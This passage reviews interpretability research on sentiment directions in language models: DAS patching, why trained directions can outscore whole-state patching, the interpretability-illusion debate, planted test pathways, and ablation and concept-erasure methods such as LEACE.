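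The filter also limits the result to phrases whose sentiment the model identifies correctly, so this test can't show whether the direction plays any part when the model gets it wrong. It is also unclear whether the filter raises or lowers the score. Some of the discarded phrases were probably borderline cases, where a small change would have flipped the answer. For others, the model may have represented the wrong sentiment, so swapping it would have moved the answer the wrong way.

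Matching the phrases by length gives each position a counterpart in the other phrase, but the words in those positions need not correspond. If one phrase had its strongest word second and the other had it fifth, the patch would give a neutral word the sentiment activation of a strong one, and vice versa. In the template, adjectives always line up with adjectives, so some of the drop from the template to the Treebank may come from mismatched words rather than from a difference in how the model represents sentiment.

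Several of the Treebank flip percentages are impossible if each of the 460 pairs counts once. For example, PCA scores 12.3%, but 56 flips would be 12.2% and 57 would be 12.4%. All eight percentages are possible with 155 pairs, so the scores may come from a smaller sample than the text describes. DAS's lead is much too large to be due to chance with either sample size.

### Why the other directions flip so few Treebank phrases

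DAS flips 53.5% of the Treebank predictions, while logistic regression flips 16.8% and mean difference 17.4%. Much of this gap arises because the flip score counts only shifts large enough to change the prediction, so it understates how well the directions found from states alone transfer to new text. DAS moves the logit difference by 47.0% on average and logistic regression by 30.8%, a ratio of about 1.5 rather than 3. An average shift of 47% is close to the point where a typical prompt flips, so many prompts flip, whereas most do not when the average is 31%.

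On the Treebank, DAS and logistic regression each keep 43% of their template effect (47.0 out of 109.8 and 30.8 out of 71.1, respectively). Mean difference keeps 37%, 2-means 33% and PCA 28%. By this measure, logistic regression transfers as well as DAS, and it flips fewer phrases mainly because its effect was already weaker on the template.

This doesn't explain why its effect was weaker to begin with. The effect of a small directional patch depends on how much the two prompts differ along the direction and how strongly the output responds to a change along it. Mean difference, 2-means, PCA and logistic regression use only the states, so they can pick up differences that later layers ignore, whereas DAS also takes the output's response into account. The later layers process film reviews with the same weights as the template, so a direction they respond to in one is likely to matter in the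 other.

This is an advantage if the aim is to change the output, but it doesn't make DAS a better measure of sentiment. DAS scores highest on the quantity it was trained to maximise, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit the training prompts or push the states outside their normal range. They included logistic regression as a check. Its 30.8% on the Treebank is in some ways the more convincing result, because its training didn't use the model's answers and a random direction scores only 0.1%.

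The researchers' fitting method may also have lowered the probe's score. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark that compares such methods on grammatical tasks, notes that Tigges and colleagues left out the probe's bias term. Without this term, the boundary between positive and negative states has to pass through the origin, even if both groups lie far to one side of it. The weights have to compensate, which can tilt the direction. In Pythia-14m, the smallest model in the benchmark, adding a bias term to an unpenalised probe raised its patching score from 0.80 to 0.85. Penalising the squared size of the weights had a larger effect, giving scores between 1.05 and 1.18. These results come from different tasks and a much smaller model, but they show that other probes can do better than one low score suggests.

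### One dimension or several

DAS can also train a subspace with several dimensions, using k directions at right angles to each other. The patch then replaces the values along all of them. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that researchers have to search for the right k by hand, and proposes a variant called Boundless DAS that learns it during training.

Tigges and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4 and more dimensions in GPT-2 small, doubling the number each time. Extra dimensions helped on the film-review adjectives but not on the adverb prompts. The Pythia-1.4b results in the table are similar. Going from one dimension to three leaves the template score at about 110%, while the share of flipped Treebank predictions falls from 53.5% to 39.4%.

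These results are consistent with a one-dimensional sentiment feature, but also with overfitting. A larger subspace has more parameters to fit, and with only 55 adjectives, the extra dimensions may capture quirks of those words. Patching all 2,048 dimensions would replace the whole state and give a score of 100%, so the Treebank score must rise again somewhere between 3 and 2,048 dimensions. Its earlier fall therefore can't mean that sentiment takes up exactly one dimension and that all the others interfere.

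The flat template score is even weaker evidence, because Tanyel and Ayvaz show mathematically that extra dimensions need not help. Let m be the average difference between the source and base states, and let w be the direction in which the logit difference rises fastest, scaled by how fast it rises. For small changes, patching a subspace changes the logit difference by v·m, where v is the part of w that lies in the subspace. The vector 2v − w is a reflection of w, so it has the same length, and (2v − w)·m can be at most ‖w‖‖m‖. Rearranging gives

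v·m ≤ ½ (w·m + ‖w‖‖m‖)

This limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, and a single well-chosen direction already reaches it. The argument assumes that all the pairs share the same w, which is plausible when they have the same answer words. Under that assumption, we would expect the score to stay at 110% as dimensions are added, even if the model spread sentiment over many dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the training score did improve with more dimensions, so the assumption can't hold exactly there.

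Like the mean difference, DAS can only pick up what differs between the positive and negative prompts. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) looked at neutral text as well, using vector representations of whole sentences. Neutral sentences differed from both negative and positive ones in a direction perpendicular to the line between them. The paper attributes this to unrelated information in the neutral sentences rather than to a curve in the sentiment axis.

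Emotional tone also varies in arousal, meaning how calm or agitated a feeling is. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) fitted a plane with one axis for valence and another for arousal. Positions along the valence axis correlated with people's ratings of individual words at up to 0.71. Arousal was harder to predict from single words, probably because it depends more on the situation. The template adjectives vary in arousal ("dull" and "horrific" are both negative), but the answer words distinguish only good from bad. Changing one number by patching could therefore be enough to change the verdict, even if the model represents much more about the review's tone.

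## When a trained direction moves the output more than the whole state does

The DAS direction for Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% on the film-review template, while copying the whole state at every position of a layer scores exactly 100%. The direction is only one of 2,048 dimensions, so a small part of the state seems to have a larger effect than all of it. This makes no sense if the score measures how much of the model's sentiment the direction carries.

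The same thing happens on CausalGym's grammatical tasks, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigate how much of such an effect comes from the model and how much from the objective used to train the direction.

### Why copying a whole layer gives exactly 100%

Copying every position of a layer has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the resulting change in the logit difference the total effect, T. The equality is exact for every pair of prompts of equal length. Copying only the final state, which is the state at the last position after the last layer, also produces T, because only a normalisation step and the unembedding follow it.

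Copying the states at only some positions can have an effect smaller or larger than T. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at the adjective and verb alone moved the logit difference by up to 121.7% of T. Copying every position gives 100%, so adding the other positions at that layer must reduce the effect. A mixture of two runs can therefore favour the source's answer more strongly than the source run does, even without a trained direction.

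### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the source and base states at one place. For small changes, moving the state by a vector v changes the logit difference by about w·v, where w is, as before, the scaled direction of steepest increase in the logit difference. This is a first-order estimate, which ignores the curvature of later layers. Copying the whole state has an effect of w·Δ. Directional patching along a unit vector d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

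(w·d)(d·Δ)

The movements along a complete set of directions at right angles to each other add up to Δ, so to first order their effects on the output add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions combined have the opposite effect. For example, if the whole state gives 1 and one direction gives 1.2, the others must add up to −0.2.

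A trained direction can move the output more than the whole state does even if the rest of the state contains no competing feature and the direction does not isolate sentiment more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz show this with a two-dimensional example. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The two prompts differ only in the first coordinate, so (1, 0) is exactly the direction of the variable. Patching along it gives an effect of 1, the same as copying the whole state.

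The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.924, 0.383), and it does better. Patching along it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of 1.207. The rest of the change is (0.146, −0.354), with an effect of −0.207. These two effects are the eigenvalues of the matrix

½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) = [[1, ½], [½, 0]]

and no single direction can have an effect outside the range between them.

The patch moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two prompts do not differ. The output responds to that coordinate, so the movement raises the score. The rest of the difference between the states has a negative effect only because it would undo this movement. There is no competing feature. The highest-scoring direction is 22.5 degrees away from the direction of the variable.

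The size of the possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. For a direction at an angle φ from Δ towards w, the effect divided by that of the whole state is

cos φ cos(θ − φ) / cos θ

This ratio is 1 if d points along Δ or along w, and greater than 1 anywhere in between. The maximum is at the halfway point, φ = θ/2, where it equals

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

A single direction can move the output 1.207 times as much as the whole state when the angle between Δ and w is 45 degrees, 1.5 times as much at 60 degrees and about 3.4 times as much at 80. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the final state for tasks with two fixed answers and found a median of 79.7 degrees, at which a single direction can have about three times the effect of the whole state. The angle is large because most of what differs between two prompts has little to do with the choice between two particular words.

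### What the training objective selects

Within the range of effects possible for a given model and set of prompts, the size of a trained direction's effect depends on the training objective. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to maximize the logit difference, so an effect of 150% counts as better than one of 100%. Cross-entropy, the more common objective for DAS, rewards a high probability for the source prompt's answer, so it also rewards larger effects until that probability is close to one.

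To test whether this explains the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the final state with different objectives, using the same prompts and random starting points, across 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the effect was above T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases in which they found any single direction that exceeded T, and the median effect on nine sentiment templates was 3.35 T. With squared error, which penalises overshooting T as well as falling short of it, the effect was typically within 3.0% of T overall and within 8.4% on the sentiment templates. Since only the objective changed, most of the excess must come from it.

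The mean difference is computed without using the output, so it isn't fitted to align with w. Consider all pairs with a negative base and a positive source, and let m be their average Δ. If every pair has the same w, the average effect of patching along d is (w·d)(d·m). Setting d = m/‖m‖ gives w·m, which is also the average effect of copying the whole state. To first order, then, patching along the mean difference moves the output no more on average than copying the whole state does, however large the angle between m and w.

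This result requires that the changes are small enough for the linear estimate, that each prompt's class determines its answer, and that the pairs share one w. Alternatively, all the pairs could change the state along a single line, and then no approximation is needed because patching along that line copies the entire change. The mean must also be fitted at the same positions where it is patched. Tigges and colleagues instead fitted the mean difference at the adjective and patched it at every position, which may be one reason it scored only 73.9%.

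The prediction holds up fairly well in six small models. Summed over all tested places, patching along the mean difference m had 0.88 times the effect of copying the whole state, patching along w had 0.93 times that effect, and patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect. None of these three directions involved any training. The larger effect comes from using a direction that lies between m and w, and training towards a larger effect is one way to find such a direction.

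### Re-running the sentiment experiment

The published 109.8% doesn't quite fit this explanation. Training optimized the effect of patching only the adjective, but the score comes from patching every position, so we can't assume that training pushed the score above 100%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code on seven models, with 22 to 28 test prompts and three trained directions per model. Like Tigges and colleagues, they reported the layer with the highest score. The 95% bands below allow for this choice. The last column gives the highest score from copying the whole state at only the adjective and verb, after the first layer.

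| Model | DAS score (%) | 95% band | Whole state at adjective and verb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.2 | 62.1 to 102.6 | 98.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 109.9 | 80.6 to 132.8 | 99.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 198.8 | 91.9 to 271.0 | 121.7 |
| Pythia-1b | 84.1 | 56.3 to 108.5 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 114.7 | 85.0 to 137.4 | 99.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124.9 | 81.8 to 160.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0 | 69.5 to 87.3 | 99.8 |

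Four scores are above 100% and three are below, so DAS does not consistently exceed whole-state patching on this task. A score above 100% still means that DAS moved the output more on the prompts tested, because the value for whole-state patching is exact. The bands show how far the score might change with other prompts. The band for Pythia-1.4b includes 100%, so its published excess may be due to chance.

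The excess over 100% is harder to dismiss for Pythia-410m. Its three trained directions scored between 198.5% and 199.0%, so the uncertainty comes from the prompts rather than from training. The band includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts, without which it would run from 104.8% to 262.3%. Whether the excess counts as statistically significant depends on the type of band, which Tanyel and Ayvaz disclose they chose after seeing the first result for this model.

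The excess is clear at the final state, but it is partly specific to the template. When directions trained on film reviews were tested on other sentiment templates, even those chosen for the largest possible effect reliably exceeded T in only 60 of 121 cases, and the median effect for cross-entropy DAS fell to 0.83 T.

### One film review inside Qwen2.5-0.5B

To show the effects at individual words, Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the film-review template through Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers and states of 896 numbers. The example review is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In this experiment, they trained each DAS direction with cross-entropy at the place where they patched it. The table gives average effects over 100 test pairs as multiples of T. The last row uses another template, in which the speaker hears a doctor say "vaccination" and the prompt ends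 with "I felt very".

| Place | DAS | Whole state | Share of DAS effect lost when attention is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 89% |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 88% |
| final state | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor) | 0.49 | about 0 | 12% |

At the final state, DAS moves the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole review would. The maximum predicted from the angle between the mean change and w is 3.14 T, so the one DAS trained is close to the best possible direction.

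At "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state moves the answer by only 0.102 T, while DAS moves it by 0.86 T. This happens because the last word attends more to "cherished" when a vector computed from the state at "cherished" (its key) better matches a vector computed at the last word (its query). Copying the whole state changes the key only as much as the two reviews differ. A patch along a trained direction can also improve this match, so the last word takes in more information from "cherished" than it would in either review.

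When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the later layers, the effect of DAS fell to 0.09 T, about the same as the effect of the whole state. At the final state, freezing makes no difference because no attention layers follow. In the training run they examined more closely, the direction raised attention to the verb only when the source review was negative. When the source was positive, it lowered attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 T. A direction that carried only the verb's sentiment should work about equally well with positive and negative sources.

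The pattern is common, though usually much weaker. Across six small models and 78 tasks, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places, with a median difference of 0.14 T. Freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching, but left 90% of the total effect of whole-state patching itself.

### A check to report alongside a trained direction

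Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same place:

1. Copy the whole state there and measure the effect. The place may matter only in combination with another, so also copy it together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer and measure how much it adds. Use the larger of the two effects.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the place.
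3. If copying the whole state has no clear positive effect but the trained direction does, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no additional training. The "Whole state" column above uses the larger value from step 1. By this check, "cherished" has an excess of 0.76 T, while the results for the second "I" and for "very" are not evidence that the model uses those places. The effect at "very" is large and runs mostly outside attention, so freezing attention alone would not have exposed it.

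The check can miss effects that require three or more parts of the sentence together. It also compares only the sizes of effects, so it can miss cases where a direction has exactly the right effect for the wrong reason.

### Is the excess an illusion or a discovery?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when two directions at right angles are combined. The activation along the first, called disconnected, differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second direction is called dormant because changing the activation along it could change the output, but that activation is the same for both prompts. Patching along the sum of the two directions shifts the activation along the dormant one by half the difference found along the disconnected one. This changes the answer as intended, although neither direction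 affects it in an ordinary run.

Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so x normally reaches the output only through the third unit. Suppose we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 to imitate changing x from 1 to 5. The difference between the hidden states is (4, 0, 4), and the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The output rises by 2 × 2 = 4 and reaches 5, as if we had changed the input, but the third unit still has its old value of 1.

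Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this effect is exactly as large as the effect of copying the whole state, so the ratio of the two is 1 and the direction passes the check. A direction can therefore be wrong even when its effect is no larger than that of the whole state.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In this task, a prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with John giving something to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction inside an MLP layer that contributes very little to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer increased the difference by 8%. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. The 3,072 neurons in each of GPT-2 small's MLP layers write to a residual stream with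 only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on later computation.

They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for sentiment directions. They found a direction in the stream that they judged faithful to the model's computation after several further tests. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole state at the same place. So a direction isn't necessarily wrong if it has a larger effect than the whole state.

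Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". (Nanda and Geiger, who disagree here, both worked on the sentiment study.) Their first objection is to the test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether most of the effect disappears. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the unit that carries the signal, so the test should not flag it. But this direction also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because a change of −0.4 in the second unit and 0.8 in the third cancels out at the output. Patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test flags the correct direction as an illusion.

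This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length one, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output rises by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, the full amount, so the apparent illusion disappears. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code does this rescaling, but they claim it would make the apparent illusion even larger. With rescaling, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line as (0, 1.6, 0.8). The toy network is too small to show whether the test works, since its output depends on the state along only one line.

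Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the MLP result. Patching along the directions in MLP layers changed the answer as intended on only 0.0% to 4.2% of prompts, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of them without intervention. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A direction can lower the logit difference by almost half and still rarely change the answer, so the two sides partly rely on different measures. Wu and colleagues add that they would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network can do even if it normally doesn't.

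The remaining disagreement is mostly about which question the experiment should answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they want to estimate before choosing a method. A dormant direction is a good discovery if the question is whether someone can change the answer by editing the state at a given place. But a patch that relies on a dormant direction gives the wrong account of how the model produces the answer by itself. Tigges and colleagues were asking about the model's own computation of sentiment, so Makelov and colleagues' concern applies to their results.

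### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches rely on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with a known answer by adding such pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two tasks tested pronouns and verb agreement rather than sentiment. The model chooses "he" or "she" after a prompt like "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet".

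Each planted unit responds to one direction u in the input x of a later MLP layer:

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any prompt in the experiment, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers do not change. A patch that pushes the state beyond its usual range can activate the unit. Liu and Chen added 24 units at a time and ran every patch with the units enabled and disabled, which shows how much of the result depends on them.

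Three versions of the pathway produce unusual activity in individual units. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combined activity is unusual. The table shows the percentage of successful DAS patches in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the logit difference.

| Model | Gender, unusual units | Gender, unusual combination | Agreement, unusual units | Agreement, unusual combination |
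|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

When DAS was trained with the planted units in place, it relied on them for most of its successes on the gender task. It hardly used them on the agreement task in GPT-2, which Liu and Chen attribute to that task's strong natural signal. Training seems to find whichever route changes the answer most easily. These results don't show how often trained models develop such pathways on their own, because Liu and Chen made the planted ones easy to exploit. Moving the state one standard deviation further along u changed the logit difference by about 3.

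Measuring how unusual the patched state looks did not reliably identify these false successes on the gender task. The distance from the patched state to its nearest natural neighbour scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were below chance because these states tended to be closer to natural states than those behind genuine successes.

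Looking at later layers works better. Liu and Chen re-ran each patch while holding every later MLP neuron within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for the versions with unusual units. It was much less reliable for unusual combinations, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

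In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers to the DAS objective also prevented most of the false successes. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help much when DAS couldn't use the directions that normally carry gender. DAS then succeeded less often, but nearly all of its remaining successes came from planted pathways.

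Liu and Chen then applied the later-layer test to the unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if it lost more than a typical logit difference when they restricted the neurons. For whole-state patching, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on agreement, where 49 of 154 successes were suspicious when they barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the largest principal component. No one knows whether these successes use an abnormal mechanism.

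The low figures for ordinary patches are encouraging, but the test can miss many false successes. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of false successes from unusual units but at most 2.6% of those from unusual combinations. The test also restricts only MLP neurons at the last position, so it does not cover pathways through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that more than half of the excess inside small models runs through attention, as at "cherished" in the film review. Ordinary DAS could therefore pass this test and still change the answer by raising attention to a word the model would otherwise largely ignore.

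## Removing the sentiment direction from every position

Ablation is a useful second test because patching along a trained direction can change the answer through a pathway the model hardly uses in ordinary runs. Tigges and colleagues removed the DAS direction from Pythia-2.8b at every token and layer, and measured how well the model could still classify real reviews.

For the Treebank, they added "Review Sentiment:" to each text and compared the model's probabilities for a positive and a negative answer. They kept only texts that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The answers also had to be among the model's ten most probable next tokens, and each text had to contain a comma, for a related experiment that ablates only at commas. Ablating the sentiment direction reduced accuracy to 62% and the logit difference by 71%, while ablating random directions changed both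 by less than 1%. On 2,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, half positive and half negative, accuracy fell to 57%.

The abstract of the 2023 version describes the Treebank result as a loss of "76% of above-chance classification accuracy". Guessing would score 50%, so the model started 50 points above chance. It lost 38 of those points, or 76%. The same calculation gives 43/50, or 86%, for IMDB.

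The model answers correctly on every text before ablation, so the drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that changed. As in the patching experiment, the filter excludes the model's mistakes, some of which ablation could correct. Suppose the model gets 80% of all texts right before any filtering. If ablation flips 38% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones, overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 57%, again a loss of 76% of the margin above chance. If ablation instead flips half of the wrong answers, accuracy falls to about 60%, a loss of 68% of that margin.

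The 71% reduction in the logit difference must have varied across texts, because a uniform reduction would have left every answer unchanged. The difference must have reversed on some texts and shrunk less on others. A low accuracy can also mean that the model gives nearly every text the same answer. Always answering "Positive" would score 50% on the balanced IMDB set, and on the Treebank set it would score the share of texts that are positive. So the 62% on Treebank need not reflect any remaining ability to tell the texts apart.

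### Zero or mean, one layer or all

Tigges and colleagues used mean rather than zero ablation on the Treebank. Both replace the sentiment activation a with a constant c, and the average squared change to the state is

E[(a − c)²] = Var(a) + (m − c)²

where m is the average activation. Any constant removes the information in a, but c = m changes the states least. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class means had activations of 6.4 and 1.4, so m was 3.9. Mean ablation moves these two states by an average squared distance of 6.25, and zero ablation by 21.46.

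*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts different ablations on a common scale. For two opposite prompts, a dose of 1 leaves a prompt's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the two, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. In the example, mean ablation is a dose of 0 for both classes. Zero ablation is a dose of 1.56 for the negative mean and −1.56 for the positive mean, so both end up more negative than a typical negative prompt. If the model then called every text negative, it would score 50% on a balanced set, as if ablation had removed the sentiment, even though every state would carry a strong negative signal.

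If the sentiment direction is ablated at only one layer, later layers can restore sentiment. The rest of the state at "superb" still identifies the word, so a later MLP could recompute that it is favourable. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, observed this kind of recovery in BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They removed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer and trained new classifiers on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, with all the words visible to the model, the later classifiers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

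Ablating at every layer deletes whatever a layer writes along the direction before the next layer can use it. This is a more thorough test, but it can't show which layer matters, and any damage builds up from layer to layer. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts, notes that erasing a concept at one layer changes the states at all later ones, so directions fitted in the unmodified model may no longer capture the concept. The paper's solution, concept scrubbing, is to fit and apply an eraser at the first layer, run the altered states through to the next layer, fit a new eraser there, and so on. Tigges and colleagues trained their DAS directions in otherwise unmodified runs, so sentiment could have survived along other directions.

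### Does the fall in accuracy show that the model uses the direction?

The random-direction control shows that deleting one dimension at every position isn't enough by itself to make Pythia-2.8b fail. But the control is weak, because a random direction usually accounts for very little of a state, so removing it changes the state less than removing the sentiment direction does.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in two Qwen2.5 models. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger. These directions span seven dimensions, and the researchers removed all seven from one layer while the model classified 600 tweets. They compared this with removing seven random dimensions. In a second comparison, they removed only part of the emotion component, so that this change was as large as the random one.

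| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length removed, emotion dimensions | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Squared length removed, random dimensions | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy lost, emotion dimensions | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Accuracy lost, random dimensions | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Extra loss from emotion dimensions at equal size | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

Matching the size of the change reduced the gap from about 9 points to between 1 and 2.5 points. On film-review sentences, the gaps after matching were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

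Most of the original effect may still be real. The squared change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the matched runs removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one, and the models could still use the rest. A better test of reliance would remove the whole sentiment component and compare the effect with that of removing another component along which the states vary as much, such as one that separates past from present tense. Khan and colleagues also recommend controls based on the data. Their experiment is milder than the one in Pythia, since it changes only one layer and the emotion dimensions contain 41% to 67% of the squared length of the models' sentiment directions.

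The result also depends on which output is measured. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a valence direction from every layer and token of three models, then measured the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier trained on each intact model's states. Accuracy on Treebank sentences fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, compared with less than 1 point for random directions. Deleting a direction that the classifier uses would lower its accuracy even if the model itself never used that direction. Radwan also used zero ablation, which can push both classes to the same side of the classifier's boundary. Tigges and colleagues measured the model's own answers, so their result is better evidence that a model relies on its sentiment direction.

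### Damage to other abilities

An ablation can also lower sentiment accuracy by damaging something else, such as the ability to follow the answer format. Elazar and colleagues used two controls to check for such damage in BERT. Their method trains a linear classifier to read a property, removes the directions it relies on, and repeats until no new classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. The first control removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the property back to the model as an extra input and retrains the word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

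The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words that are visible in the input, which is about 94% without intervention.

| Property removed | Directions removed | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) | After giving the property back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
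| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

Removing information about grammatical relations took out nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and giving the labels back didn't fully restore its performance. A classifier could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label, but removing that information didn't hurt performance, so the final prediction step evidently didn't depend on it.

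Removing one direction per layer should do less collateral damage than removing hundreds, but the method still matters. *LEACE* reports Pythia-1.4b's text prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The loss was 0.70 without intervention and 0.72 after random erasure. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from every layer raised it to 2.25 with the paper's method and 3.44 with an older, less precise one. An experiment using only the older method would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Even the more precise method may cause some unrelated damage. In three of the four Pythia models tested, the scrubbed model predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

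The corresponding check for sentiment would be to run the ablated model on ordinary text and on other classification questions in the same format. If it could still distinguish sports reviews from restaurant reviews but not good reviews from bad ones, general damage to the model would be an unlikely explanation for the failure.

### What removing one direction guarantees

*LEACE* proves that if all classes have the same mean state, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, and that the converse also holds. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

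When the loss is convex, equal class means are enough to prevent a linear classifier from beating a constant one. A linear classifier's average output on a class is its output at the class mean, and its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. If the classes have the same mean, giving every text the output at that mean therefore does at least as well as the classifier. If the means differ, adding a small weight along the mean difference to a constant logistic regression classifier lowers its loss.

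For two classes, projecting out the mean difference is therefore enough. In the two-dimensional example, it sends both the positive mean (4, 5) and the negative mean (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). Removing the DAS direction makes the two means equal only if that direction is parallel to the mean difference. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.861, so removing the DAS direction leaves √(1 − 0.861²), or about 51%, of the length of the mean difference between the template adjectives. Later layers or a new linear classifier could still use this remainder.

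Plain projection is also not the smallest change that makes the means equal. Let δ be the mean difference, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the states, which describes how they vary. For two classes, and assuming Σ has an inverse, the LEACE method replaces a state x with

x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

This still moves x along δ, but Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is equivalent to LEACE if the data have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. The variance of real states can be very unequal. In the smaller model that Khan and colleagues tested, one direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance among neutral texts.

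*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes, and that a linear score can still rank texts better than chance when the class means are equal. For example, suppose three quarters of positive texts have a score of 1 and the rest −3, while three quarters of negative texts have −1 and the rest 3. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies 75% of the texts correctly. The theorem rules out an improvement in average loss but not in accuracy, and here the few errors are large enough to keep the average loss from improving.

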